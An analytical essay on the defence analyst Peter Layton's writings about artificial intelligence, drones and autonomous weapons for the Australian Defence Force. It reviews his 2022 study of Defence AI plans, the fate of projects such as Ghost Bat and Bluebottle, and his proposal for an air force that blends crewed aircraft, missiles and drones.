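# Peter Layton on AI and uncrewed systems in Australia's defence, including AUKUS

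## Who Peter Layton is and how he sees military AI

Peter Layton is an Australian defence analyst and a retired group captain, a rank equal to colonel, of the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF). He writes about what the Australian Defence Force (ADF), which comprises Australia's navy, army and air force, should do with artificial intelligence (AI), missiles and uncrewed systems. An uncrewed system, commonly called a drone, is a vehicle with no person aboard. A distant operator or its own software may steer it. An autonomous system is a machine that can carry out part or all of a task without step-by-step human control.

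Layton came to military AI from flying and force planning. He flew fast jets and maritime patrol aircraft, worked on major equipment projects and served as a defence attaché, according to *Peter Layton (Dr)*, a speaker profile from the Queensland branch of the Australian Institute of International Affairs (AIIA). The US Secretary of Defense gave him the Exceptional Public Service Medal for work at the Pentagon on force structure, meaning the mix of units, equipment and people that a military keeps. His doctorate, from the University of New South Wales, is on grand strategy, the study of how a state uses all its resources to reach its long-term aims. He is now a visiting fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute, at Griffith University in Queensland, and an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, according to the Lowy Institute's contributor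 page *Peter Layton*. He explains software where he has to, but he keeps returning to the force planner's question of what a military should own and in what numbers.

His main writings on AI and uncrewed forces are these:

- March 2018: *Algorithmic Warfare*, a paper for the RAAF's Air Power Development Centre, with a short version in the journal *Over the Horizon* that April.
- January 2021: *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a paper for the Australian Defence College.
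- 2022: *Evolution not Revolution*, a study of Australia's defence AI plans for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg.
- 2023: an article on "robot warfighting" for *The Interpreter*, the Lowy Institute's online magazine.
- 2024: *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, a book written with the security scholar Ash Rossiter.
- September–October 2024: *Australia's Grand Strategies and the Royal Australian Air Force*, an article for the US Air Force's Air University.
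- June 2025: *Heterogeneous air power is here*, in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*.
- 2025: *Building an Air Force for a Long, Big War*, in the journal *Contemporary Issues in Air and Space Power*.
- 2026: *The New Heterogenous Air Force Model*, in the US *Air & Space Power Journal*.
- March 2026: *Heterogenous Air Power at War*, a talk at the RAAF's air power conference in Canberra.

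Defence published Layton's 2018 and 2021 papers with the usual disclaimer that the views are the author's own, so he has a ready audience inside the department but does not speak for it.

### A civilian technology with sharp edges

Layton defines AI by what it does and distrusts definitions that measure it against the human mind. He calls it a general-purpose technology like electricity, which is now so common that people take it for granted. In his 2021 paper, he expected AI to spread through most military machines in the same way. The military led technical development during the Cold War and could set the pace of its own changes, but it did not drive the rise of AI. In *Algorithmic Warfare*, he writes that demand for speech recognition, face recognition and self-driving cars now determines which chips exist and what they cost. In *The ADF could be doing much more with artificial intelligence*,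 a companion piece to his 2022 study, he says that the military "comes late to the game".

Layton concludes that commercial developers may make a weapon obsolete on their own timetable. He also reasons that because everyone can buy much the same hardware, the advantage goes to whoever has the better algorithms and trains them better. In his view, a small state or a non-state group may field something nobody expected.

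Layton sees AI as useful first because it can find patterns in more data than people can read. His example from 2018 is a US Air Force sensor that films a whole city. Twenty analysts working around the clock could use only about a tenth of what it collected. AI also helps when speed matters, as in missile defence, and with unfamiliar kinds of data, such as raw radar measurements, which people find harder to understand than video.

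The weakness Layton stresses most is brittleness, AI's tendency to fail when its setting changes slightly. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best Go player, could play only on a standard-sized board, and a different size would have required new training and code. Such a system gives little warning that it has reached its limits, so it may fail suddenly where a person would get gradually worse. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, also makes it hard to explain why a machine gave a particular answer.

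In both papers, Layton put general AI, able to match people at any task, several decades away, and he planned only for narrow AI built for one kind of job. He wrote before general-purpose language models came into wide use, and his forecast now looks much too slow. His warning about brittleness has held up better, partly because it also depends on enemies, who will try to deceive the machine. Layton noted that fooling an algorithm takes considerably less effort than developing one.

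His remedy is human-machine teaming, which divides a task between people and AI-enabled machines so that each does what it does best. He cites a 2005 chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two ordinary players with three ordinary computers won because they had worked out a better way of using the machines. Layton concluded that how people and machines work together might matter more than the quality of either. The chess evidence is weaker now, because engines have become so strong that a human partner adds little. His other argument, also based on the machines of 2018, is more relevant to war. Reliable information is scarce on battlefields, enemies work to keep it scarce, and people could generalise from limited information better than those machines could.

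### "Do things better" or "do better things"

The main question in *Algorithmic Warfare*, which Layton took from American debates, is whether AI will let armed forces "do things better" or "do better things". Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, had argued for both at different times.

To do things better, a military adds AI to the network that already links its sensors, headquarters and weapons. The AI interprets the network's data faster, so commanders decide sooner than their opponents, but units and equipment stay much the same. To do better things, a military uses machines for much of the fighting, with a few crewed ships and aircraft working among many cheap uncrewed ones, an arrangement Layton summarises as "humans command, machines do".

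This second course would bring back mass, the ability to use large numbers of weapons or vehicles at once. It would also change how attrition, the gradual loss of people and equipment in combat, affects a small force. A country that keeps an important capability in one or two large ships can lose all of it in a day, while one that spreads it across many cheap vehicles loses it slowly. Layton added that small wealthy countries might come to field more combat power than large poor ones. Australia fits the description of a small wealthy country, though he did not name it there.

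Layton left the question open in 2018, but his later work is less neutral. In the 2022 study, he judged that Australia treats AI as a sustaining innovation, a way to do existing tasks better without reorganising. Since 2025, his air force proposals have called for a different mix of forces.

Layton had a narrower aim in the 2021 paper. Many armed forces had written plans for acquiring AI, and he wanted to complement those plans with ideas about how teams of people and machines would fight at sea, on land and in the air. He offered the ideas for debate.

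### A "Dreadnought moment"

In *The Artificial Intelligence Battlespace*, an early 2021 commentary for RUSI, Layton wrote that the AI battlefield might be "more evolutionary than revolutionary". His tone had changed by 2023, when a large war was under way in Ukraine.

The *Interpreter* article begins with two events in one week. Australian-made cardboard drones attacked an airbase inside Russia and may have destroyed several fast jets. Then on 28 August Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. An attritable system is built for reuse but cheap enough to risk. The United States was worried about a war over Taiwan, where China could far outnumber its forces. Layton contrasted attritable systems with Australia's Triton surveillance drone, which is very capable but costs A$180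 million, so Australia can afford few of them.

He called this "a modern Dreadnought moment", after the British battleship of 1906 that made existing warships obsolete. He wrote that defence forces now had to adopt robots quickly and rebuild themselves around human-machine teaming.

The article does not fully support the comparison. Replicator was about a week old and had built nothing. The future Layton went on to describe also still includes crewed ships, aircraft and tanks, with many of the robots protecting them, whereas *Dreadnought* left its predecessors no such role. The book he published with Rossiter a year later is more cautious. Tyler Hughes, a US Air Force officer who reviewed it for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found that the two do not say exactly how or when robots will change war. They expect robots to replace some of the people in combat, and most of those robots to be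 small, expendable and used in swarms.

### Autonomous weapons

A force with thousands of autonomous machines will contain some that can kill. Opponents of such weapons hold that no machine should decide to kill a person, because this treats people as objects without moral standing. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban, adds that machines cannot tell fighters from civilians the way people can, a distinction the law of armed conflict requires every combatant to make.

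Layton's first answer, in 2018, was that a machine calculates probabilities and makes no moral judgement. The commander who activates it and gives it a task makes that judgement and must answer for the result. He conceded that lethal machines were unwise in most counter-insurgencies, where fighters hide among the population, but thought they suited the sea, the air and remote land, where civilians are few or easy to identify.

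He also suggested that if an unscrupulous enemy used indiscriminate machines, the principle of military necessity offered a legal way to reply in kind, though he observed that Western forces do not fight that way at present. This legal argument is the weakest step in the paper, because on the prevailing view of the law, necessity limits force within the rules and does not excuse breaking them.

In 2023 Layton wrote that robots are indirect-fire weapons like artillery and land mines, which usually kill out of the sight or control of whoever activates them. He argued that soldiers have procedures for using such weapons well and will not want to waste robots on tasks that bring no military success. He also expected most robots to be unarmed. He accepted the main objection, which is that nobody can foresee every situation and a robot might misunderstand one and attack.

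The comparison with artillery holds for distance, since gunners have been killing people they cannot see for more than a century, but it fails on the choice of target. A gun crew picks a point on the map, while an autonomous weapon may search an area and use software to choose what to strike. The software could mistake an ambulance for an army truck, a kind of error that a shell cannot make. Land mines are a closer comparison but an awkward precedent, since by Layton's own count in 2018, 164 states had signed the treaty banning them. In 2025 Layton himself wrote that uncrewed systems are "not similar to say artillery shells of earlier times" because they are precise and can often locate targets independently. He was discussing firepower, not ethics, but the point still counts against his earlier argument.

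*Algorithmic Warfare* offers a better precedent, the Harpoon anti-ship missile of the 1970s, which could switch on its radar, examine the picture and determine which ship to attack. Navies kept such missiles within the law through training and rules about when to fire. This precedent only partly supports Layton's case, because a Harpoon is conventionally programmed and gives the same output for the same input. Machines that learn, by his own account, behave less regularly, and testers can try only a fraction of the situations they may meet. A commander who is to take the blame for a weapon has to understand it, which is much harder with machines that learn.

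The appeal to soldiers' self-interest is also flawed, because it protects civilians only when an army is not trying to hit them. Layton mentions in the same article that Russia was using drones against hospitals.

He sounds much more worried in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence in Modern Warfare*, an undated account of a seminar he gave, paraphrased by Kiseki Fujisawa, a law student at Griffith University. By Fujisawa's account, Layton warned that biased training data could distort life-and-death decisions and that machines might misread a tense situation and escalate it. He wanted people "in the loop", where the machine cannot act without their approval, or "on the loop", where they watch and can step in. He also called for binding treaties to limit the development and deployment of autonomous weapons.

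Parts of the seminar account are hard to reconcile with Layton's published work. According to the account, he said it is often unclear who would be responsible for an unlawful attack, but in 2018 he had said it was the chain of command. In 2023 he wrote that controlling the technology would be impractical because so much of it is commercial. That view is consistent with wanting rules on use, but less consistent with wanting a treaty that limits development. He may have changed his mind, or the account may have paraphrased him too strongly. His signed work is a safer guide to his views, and it supports human responsibility and restricted use more clearly than it supports a treaty.

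### AUKUS and the official documents

Layton's advice is for Australia, which plans its defence with allies. AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in September 2021. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II develops advanced technologies. According to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, Pillar II began with cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technologies and undersea capabilities. In April 2022 the partners added hypersonic weapons and defences against them, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing. AI is now grouped with autonomy, so Pillar II covers uncrewed systems. Its progress has been uneven. None of Layton's works listed above is mainly about AUKUS.

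A series of Australian government documents forms the policy background to his writing. The 2020 Force Structure Plan set out what the ADF would buy. It came with a Defence Strategic Update that, according to the foreword to *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, allocated money to begin bringing AI into Defence. The 2023 Defence Strategic Review re-examined the ADF's posture and structure. In 2024 the government issued its first National Defence Strategy (NDS), now its main defence policy document, and a spending plan called the Integrated Investment Program. Aina Turillazzi finds in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* that the ADF's AI is largely financed through the same channels as its data infrastructure and command systems. Layton based his 2025 case for a different kind of air force on the 2024 strategy's warning about protracted regional conflict. A second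 NDS followed in 2026.

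## The 2022 study of Australia's defence AI plans

Layton wrote *Evolution not Revolution* for the Defense AI Observatory, a research group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg that follows how armed forces use AI. He worked from public documents: strategies from the Department of Defence and the three services, the government's equipment plan, official web pages and the trade press. His quotations from officers, scientists and executives all come from published articles.

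This method can show what Defence said it wanted from AI, what it planned to buy and which office controlled the money, but not whether the machines worked or what planners were discussing in secret. The public record also had large gaps in mid-2022. Defence had written an AI strategy but not released it, the RAAF had published no formal document on AI, and the government had not released a review of defence innovation that was due at the end of 2021. A military with a radical plan for AI would have good reason not to publish it, so it is safest to treat Layton's main finding as one about the ADF's public thinking.

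### Four uses for AI

The *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, which the ADF published in late 2020, was the nearest thing to official doctrine. Layton treated it as the ADF's main statement on AI because people in Defence had conflated AI and autonomy for about five years. He thought this confused a technology, AI, with a function, autonomy. For example, software that ranks options for a commander uses AI but doesn't steer a vehicle.

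In the Concept, the ADF planned to put AI into teams under human command for four purposes. It would become more efficient by giving machines the tasks they do faster and more reliably than people. It would gain mass by owning many small, cheap systems instead of a few very expensive ones. Software would help commanders understand what was happening and make better decisions. Machines would also go into danger in place of people.

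The services had similar hopes. The army, whose 2018 strategy began the ADF's formal thinking on the subject, wanted more combat power without more recruits, and supplies that arrived when units needed them instead of being stockpiled. The navy wanted new systems that could join a force and be ready to fight within days. The RAAF's chief talked mostly about productivity and looked forward to the end of "boring menial tasks".

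Layton concluded that the ADF saw AI as a sustaining innovation, one that improves how a force already fights. A disruptive innovation makes new ways of fighting possible and so changes what a force builds and how it organises itself. The terms come from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who used them to explain why successful companies lose to newcomers whose products look inferior at first. Layton feared that an enemy could similarly use AI to fight in a new way and beat a force that had used it only to speed up its existing way of fighting.

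Layton's best evidence is about organisation. The ADF expected AI to enhance, augment or replace equipment it already had, and it set up a central office to coordinate the services without altering them. Layton inferred that Defence would absorb AI as "just another new technology" and that the navy, army and air force would stay much as they were. He saw one benefit in this, which was that Australia's forces would find it easier to keep working with those of its major allies, who were doing the same.

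The aim of mass does not fit this verdict easily. A military that moves from a few superb platforms to many cheap ones has changed what it buys and how it fights, which is most of what disruption means. In his account of the Concept, Layton writes that the ADF can "move away from" its small number of platforms, but in his summary it expands the existing force by "adding" small systems. Only the second description supports his verdict, so his conclusion depends more on what Defence planned to buy than on what it wrote about mass.

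### Three projects and a shopping list

Layton picked out three research projects, including the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, a jet-powered drone with fighter-like performance that Boeing Australia designed to fly with crewed aircraft. Boeing and the RAAF started work on it in 2017 and had invested about €100 million. Boeing first tested machine learning on four small drones, which could detect, decide and act during a mission. The Ghost Bat prototype flew in February 2021, and the government then announced that seven more would enter service in 2024–25. Layton expected the aircraft to enter limited operational service in 2024, before the US services had anything similar.

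The M113 is an old tracked troop carrier. BAE Systems Australia converted two in 2019 to drive with or without a crew, then another 16 in a €5 million project that also paid for two years of testing. Four took part in a live-fire exercise in the Northern Territory in 2021. The army used the vehicles to learn what autonomy was good for and did not plan to use them in combat.

The Bluebottle, an uncrewed boat from the Sydney company Ocius, runs on sun, wind and waves at about five knots and carries some 300 kilograms of sensors. Boats in a group manoeuvre independently towards a shared goal, such as intercepting a ship. In 2021, four Bluebottles patrolled Indian Ocean waters off northern Australia, where they could detect an unauthorised vessel, alert a command centre ashore and move closer to inspect it. Layton thought the Bluebottle was close to operational use.

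The 2020 Force Structure Plan included much larger sums. Layton found six projects in it that would make extensive use of AI. He gave their budgets in euros, with a single estimate for each of the four projects due to start in the 2020s.

| Project | What Defence would buy | Acquisition period | Budget range | Layton's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaming Air Vehicles (air force) | Remotely piloted or autonomous combat aircraft, including Ghost Bat | 2026–2040 | €5–7.4bn | €6.15bn |
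| Integrated Undersea Surveillance System (navy) | A surveillance network, possibly with uncrewed vessels | 2025–2040 | €3.38–5bn | €4.19bn |
| Joint Air Battle Management System (air force) | Earlier and clearer warning of air and missile threats | 2023–2031 | €1.2–1.9bn | €1.55bn |
| Distributed Ground Station Australia (air force) | A centre to analyse data from surveillance aircraft | 2024–2031 | €0.8–1.2bn | €1.01bn |
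| Future Autonomous Vehicles (army) | Uncrewed vehicles for a force of up to a brigade | 2033–2040 | €5–7.5bn | none |
| Emerging Technologies (information and cyber) | AI and other new technology for cyber and intelligence work | 2033–2040 | €1.14–1.7bn | none |

The four estimates add up to about €12.9 billion. Each covers a whole project, including aircraft, sensors and buildings, and Layton could not separate out the software, so the total is not a measure of Australia's AI budget. The two largest projects also run to 2040. Still, the list supports his argument. The army's uncrewed brigade, which comes closest to a new kind of force, was not due to start until 2033, and Defence described the new combat drones as a complement to its existing aircraft.

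### Why good ideas stalled

An idea had to pass through three organisations to reach the forces:

1. The Defence Science and Technology Group, Defence's research agency, paid for early research from its Next Generation Technologies Fund, which had about €500 million for the decade to 2025–26.
2. The Defence Innovation Hub, in the department's industry policy division, paid for prototypes and demonstrations. It had about €540 million for ten years and took projects to levels 6 to 8 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, where level 9 means that a system has proved itself in use.
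3. The Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group, the purchasing agency, bought the finished product.

Problems arose when work passed between organisations, because each had its own responsibilities and ambitions. Researchers could choose a subject that the rest of Defence did not consider important, and the Hub could then pay to develop it into a working prototype that nobody had asked for. The purchasing agency could not buy the technology unless the developer found a problem for it to solve. The Hub told companies in its guide: "Acquisition decisions are made through separate processes that you will need to navigate."

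Richard Williamson of the Defence Science Centre supplied Layton's best example. The Hub put $7.35 million into an alternative to the navy's rigid-hull inflatable boats after the purchasing agency had committed $53.3 million to 41 boats of an existing design, so even an excellent new boat would have had no buyer.

Layton also saw a financial problem in the Hub's attempt to act as a venture capital fund inside Defence. A venture fund expects many of its investments to fail and relies on a few large successes, while government purchasing rules exist to stop officials from taking that kind of risk.

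The people Layton quotes agreed that the system was broken but wanted to fix different parts of it. Williamson wanted to align the Hub with the purchasing agency. Alex Zelinsky, a former chief defence scientist, wanted a seamless connection between the research fund and the Hub. Chris Deeble, who ran Northrop Grumman's Australian business, wanted every stage to feed the next. Jason Scholz, head of the Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre, said, "You didn't get Uber from within the taxi industry," so he wanted to move money from big, long-term purchases to short, high-impact projects.

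Several of these people stood to gain from the changes they proposed, most obviously Scholz, whose centre was financed by the research fund. But his is the only one of the four proposals that addresses Layton's larger complaint. A smoother pathway would only speed up the delivery of what the services already want, so if they want AI to improve their existing units, they will get better versions of those units.

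### The gamble Layton recommended

Layton ended by suggesting that it "might be time" for Australia to treat AI as a disruptive innovation. Australia cannot match the size of the largest forces in its region, so some strategists want it to rely on better technology. Layton thought AI could strengthen the whole ADF, but that the 2022 plans would probably bring only gradual improvements.

Layton thought it reasonable to worry that rethinking a military around AI is intellectually hard and could leave Australia with force structures that no one has tried in war. He weighed these concerns against the danger that China's People's Liberation Army would make disruptive AI work first and suddenly surpass every other military in the region in quality as well as numbers. Small firms' lack of capital and the appeal of American equipment would make any Australian alternative harder to build.

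The comparison is incomplete because Layton never says what the disruptive force would look like. A minister cannot judge whether the risk is worth taking without knowing how many crewed ships or aircraft Australia would give up, and what it would get in return. Restructuring would not remove the danger from China either, because Australia's new kind of force could fail while China's succeeds.

A cheaper answer might be to attack the enemy's AI. The ADF had considered this in the 2020 Concept, in a passage Layton found rather innovative. The ADF could fool an AI system's sensors, block its link to human controllers, corrupt its data or destroy the machine. Defence was also learning to collect intelligence on opponents' algorithms. A country can do all this without rebuilding its own forces, but the ADF recognised that it would struggle against large swarms of small machines.

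Layton's remaining argument is that defence forces take decades to change, so a government that waits for proof of a new way of fighting will get it only when another country wins that way. This is a good reason to run large experiments with different kinds of forces now, but a weaker reason to commit to one of them.

### A new owner for innovation

The government came to share Layton's low opinion of the pathway. In April 2023 it announced that it would replace both the research fund and the Hub with the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA). The Defence Strategic Review had found both "no longer fit for purpose", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Government announces most significant reshaping of Defence innovation in decades* (2023). ASCA would get A$3.4 billion over ten years, only A$591 million of it on top of existing plans.

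ASCA's design addresses two of the three complaints. It took over from two of the three owners, and the head of the purchasing agency helps guide it, along with the vice chief of the defence force and the chief defence scientist. Its projects are supposed to start from a military problem, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator is up and running* (2023). For example, for a pitch day in October 2026, ASCA (2026) asked companies how Defence could better hide the movements and intentions of its forces. Starting from a problem makes an unwanted prototype less likely. The government also promised more flexible purchasing, but a public agency that takes risks still has to explain its losses.

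Layton had expected the review of innovation to change the system in "fairly predictable ways". He underestimated the structural changes, since the government abolished two of the system's three main parts within about a year. But he was right that a new structure would not by itself give Defence a new idea of what AI is for.

Outside analysts still see a gap between developing prototypes and bringing them into service. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Aligning for advantage* (2025) recommends that ASCA learn from Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation hub. Turillazzi wants a fast route for buying software and warns that late delivery tempts the forces to rely on prototypes too early. These recommendations don't measure ASCA's results, but they describe much the same weakness that Layton found in the old system.

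### The three projects in 2026

Ghost Bat is years behind the schedule Layton expected. *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the RAAF had eight early aircraft in testing and was on course to have ten operational ones by 2028. Layton had taken his date from the government's announcement, which shows the limits of relying on official plans.

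Even so, the aircraft has made clear technical progress. In December 2025 a Ghost Bat fired its first air-to-air missile, at a target drone, using data from a crewed fighter. It released its first bomb a year later, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026). The Ghost Bat flew itself to a good release position, and a Boeing operator on the ground authorised the attack.

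Whether Ghost Bat is a sustaining or a disruptive innovation depends on how many Australia buys. Boeing's program director, Glen Ferguson, told Arthur that such drones are "not replacement aircraft", which suggests they would assist the existing force. But Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, was considering at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, and the government wants each Ghost Bat to cost a tenth as much as a crewed one. Ten aircraft are too few to reach that ratio, which would require the air force to plan, train and accept losses differently.

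The autonomous M113 is still experimental, as Layton said it would be. BAE's version took part in the Talisman Sabre exercise in 2025, and McHerron's *More than just uncrewed* (2026) reports that full autonomy remains elusive. The army has also armed a test vehicle with machine guns, but soldiers steer it by remote control from up to 1,000 metres away, according to Defence Connect's *Australian M113 APCs placed on hold pending precautionary safety checks, training controls*. Meanwhile, the army is buying 129 crewed Redback infantry fighting vehicles to replace obsolete ones. The national audit office (ANAO) gives a final delivery date of December 2028, which independent reviewers consider highly challenging.

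Bluebottle is the project that succeeded. The navy had 15 of the vessels by early 2026, most of them already monitoring Australia's northern approaches, according to EX2's *Ocius Technology awarded $176 million contract to mass-produce Bluebottle USVs*. In March 2026 the government ordered 40 more, which will create one of the world's largest fleets of its kind, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government invests $176 million in new fleet of Australian-made uncrewed vessels* (2026). The boats cost A$4.4 million each, and all 40 together cost slightly less than a single Triton surveillance drone.

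So the old pathway could work, though slowly. Defence first funded the Bluebottle in 2015, through a program that the Hub later absorbed, and placed a large production order 11 years later. The order provides the kind of mass that the ADF described in 2020. However, the boats mostly do surveillance, which the navy has always done, and they operate under the same commanders as before.

### Defence's AI policy in 2026

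Much of the Australian Department of Defence's current rules, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), would be familiar to readers of Layton's study. Defence hopes that AI will make sense of large volumes of data, take on dangerous or repetitive work, improve logistics, defend against cyber attacks and reduce risk to personnel. These aims include better decisions, efficiency and safety from the 2020 list, but not mass, and Defence does not mention changing the structure of the force.

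That omission is only modest evidence for Layton's view, because the policy sets rules for using AI responsibly and a force plan would belong in a different document. Most of the policy is about accountability. A named official must answer for each AI-enabled function at every stage, from research to disposal, and must record any handover to a successor. Staff must seek legal advice early when they put AI into a weapon. Defence holds, as Layton did in 2018, that a person always remains responsible.

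Some critics think that even this conventional use of AI is moving too fast. *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, published in The Strategist, argues that faster alerts could push leaders towards escalation in a crisis over Taiwan before they know what is happening, and that the software should pause at set points for human review. This challenges Layton's description of the sustaining approach as "playing safe", because an AI system that only speeds up existing decisions can still help to start a war.

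Senior officers now describe technology in stronger terms than planners did in 2020. In an August 2026 speech, the Chief of the Defence Force said that new technologies had significantly transformed the battlefield and that distance no longer protected Australia as it once had (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The ADF has been slower to develop its thinking about how to fight with these technologies. In December 2025, five years after the Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems, ASPI was still calling for a new joint concept for autonomous warfare to unite the three services' separate visions.

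## The proposal for an air force of crewed aircraft, missiles and drones

Layton has since described the kind of force that his 2022 study left undefined, first in a 2025 article about the RAAF, then in a 2026 article for the US Air Force's Air University and a talk at the RAAF's air power conference in March 2026. He calls his model heterogeneous air power, meaning that it blends crewed aircraft, rockets, missiles and drones instead of centring on crewed aircraft.

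### Losses that factories cannot replace

Layton's proposal is for a war lasting years and involving a great power. Australia last fought one in 1939–45, when attrition decided most of the air war. Germany and Japan could not replace experienced crews even while their factories were building more aircraft, so they rushed recruits through training and lost them faster. From the 1950s, Western planners expected a war with the Soviet Union to turn nuclear after a brief opening phase, so they saw little point in being able to replace aircraft. Layton says "one-shot air forces" suited such a war. He wants air forces to regain resilience (quick recovery from losses), scalability (quick expansion) and mass.

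Layton gives the example of a force of 100 combat aircraft that loses 2 per cent of its remaining strength every day. The RAAF is about that size: *Australia's Grand Strategies and the Royal Australian Air Force* lists 72 F-35As, 24 Super Hornets and 12 Growlers in 2024. Without replacements, the force would fall to 50 aircraft after about 34 days. To stay at 100, it would need two new aircraft a day, or 60 a month. The F-35 production line, the fastest in the West, completes 13 a month for all its customers and takes 18 months to build each one. Europe's best rate is about three Rafales a month.

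Layton says that four F-35 production lines could hold the force steady, but replacing 60 losses a month at 13 aircraft per line would take 4.6 lines. With four lines, the force would shrink until losses equalled deliveries, at about 87 aircraft. With one, it would settle at about 22. His claim that losses at the World War II rate would require more than 75 lines is less useful. He seems to have divided the roughly 1,000 aircraft that the US Army Air Forces lost each month by 13, but that air force had far more than 100 aircraft.

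The 2 per cent loss rate is an assumption, and Layton accepts that nobody can estimate attrition accurately before a war. He cites a study of a war over Taiwan that assumed 5 per cent losses in each encounter. A constant rate is also unrealistic, because commanders who are losing aircraft fly them less, as Russia and Ukraine both did in 2022. But this supports his argument, because an air force that holds back its aircraft to protect them needs something else to fight with.

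A country could instead buy enough crewed aircraft in peacetime to absorb years of losses. Layton rejects this because of the cost of the aircraft, their bases and their skilled staff.

Israel lost no crewed aircraft in its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, which seems to contradict the arithmetic on aircraft losses. Layton replies that the war was short, the opponents were badly matched and Israel chose when to start. This is a fair answer about loss rates, because Australia could not count on choosing when a war with a great power starts.

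The details of the campaign are less favourable to him. By Layton's account, Israeli F-35s gathered electronic intelligence, F-15s and F-16s fired ballistic missiles from outside the range of Iran's defences, and covert teams attacked radars with small drones and anti-tank missiles. Together they destroyed about 80 of the 100 anti-aircraft missile systems in the areas they attacked. Israel's surveillance drones could then search for Iran's missile launchers with a reasonable chance of surviving, and Israel put some 400 of about 500 launchers out of action. Layton stresses that drones flew 70 per cent of the offensive flying hours, but counting hours favours machines that circle for most of the day. Israel did fight with a mix, and its crewed aircraft helped destroy the air defences that threatened the drones.

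### Six air wars in six weeks

That war was one of six that Layton uses as evidence, all under way between 5 May and 16 June 2025. The United States was finishing a campaign against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, while Israel fought the Houthis separately. India and Pakistan fought for four days. The wars in Ukraine and Myanmar continued throughout.

Layton concludes that most states, and some armed groups, can now mount the large, mixed air attacks that once only the United States could. The Houthis, for example, have no air force. American forces hit some 1,000 Houthi targets and lost seven Reaper drones, but the Houthis kept their launch units small, hidden and moving. The Houthis agreed to stop attacking ships, then started again two months later. Layton concedes that they survived "not in good shape", so this is more evidence of endurance than of success.

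The wars also support his claim that crewed aircraft have become harder to use. India and Pakistan kept their crewed aircraft in their own airspace but still suffered losses, and they fired more than 100 long-range air-to-air missiles at each other. Russian bombers launched cruise missiles without entering Ukrainian airspace. Ukraine used 117 small drones to destroy or badly damage some 20 bombers and other aircraft at Russian bases, and one of its uncrewed boats shot down two Russian fighters.

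However, only the war in Ukraine resembles the long, large war that Layton has in mind, and its armies face each other across land. An audience member at the conference asked whether people were mistaking the number of drones there for their effectiveness, since the drones had not reversed Russia's gains. Layton answered that a country of 40 million people had held off one of 130 million for more than three years. Holding on may be enough for Australia, whose strategy is to deny an enemy success. Still, it is hard to say how much drones contributed to Ukraine's resistance, because Layton also credits foreign weapons and intelligence, and Ukrainian willpower.

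There is better evidence from Myanmar that defenders can counter cheap drones. Its military advanced for the first time in four years after it acquired new drones, powered paragliders and Chinese equipment to jam the resistance's modified hobby drones. In Ukraine, Russia avoided jamming by steering small drones through fibre-optic cables up to 40 kilometres long. Jamming has forced drone makers to keep changing their designs, which is consistent with Layton's point that Ukraine takes about three months to get a drone from prototype to front line. A force that bought and stored a large stock of one model would end up with outdated drones.

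Layton is sceptical of lasers, which he says people have called the next big thing since at least 1955. Rain, fog and haze weaken them, and he argues that lasers good enough to stop drones would be even more dangerous to crewed aircraft. That last claim is doubtful, because a fighter can release a missile from far away, while a cheap attack drone has to fly right up to what the laser protects.

### The case for cheap weapons

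Layton wants planners to notice that Russia makes far more missiles and drones than combat aircraft. In mid-2025, according to his talk, it was making about two combat aircraft a month, along with 15 hypersonic missiles, 70 ballistic missiles, 60 cruise missiles, 7,100 Shahed-type drones and more than 170,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones. A Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range drone that explodes on its target. An FPV drone is a small drone whose pilot sees through its camera.

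These figures are later than those in Layton's two articles, which give about 500 Shaheds and 300,000 FPV drones a month. The Air University article dates those estimates to late 2024. Elsewhere, the talk gives 7,500 Shaheds a month. All the figures are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap between two aircraft and thousands of drones.

Russia achieved this by making the Shahed simpler. According to the Air University article, Russia has been trying to cut the drone's price from $375,000 to about $50,000, and had launched some 54,500 Shaheds by the end of 2025. It also flies plywood and foam decoys that cost a tenth as much as an attack drone and look like one on radar. In the six weeks Layton studied, Russia sent about 4,000 drones against Ukrainian cities and probably hit something with 700, a success rate that an air force could not accept for crewed aircraft.

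The obvious reply is that a fighter, unlike a Shahed, can fly many missions. At a daily loss rate of 2 per cent, it would last 50 days on average. Layton argues that production rates make up the difference in a major war, but he counts items, and an FPV drone does far less damage than a fighter's load of bombs. He notes that large glide bombs deliver more explosive than small drones and missiles can. He does not compare the cost of destroying the same target by each method, which would be a better measure.

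### The 20-40-40 ratio

Layton suggests that an air force might draw 20 per cent of its combat power from crewed aircraft, 40 per cent from expendable weapons such as rockets and cruise missiles, and 40 per cent from reusable drones. In The Strategist he takes the ratio from Britain's 2025 defence review. In the Air University article he attributes it more exactly to the British Army, which wanted to become more lethal without recruiting more soldiers. The Army's first 20 per cent is conventional equipment such as tanks and artillery, so applying the ratio to an air force is an analogy and does not show how many fighters one needs.

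He also considers the US Navy's idea of moving gradually to 40 per cent crewed fighters and 60 per cent drones. He thinks it leaves out what other uncrewed weapons can do.

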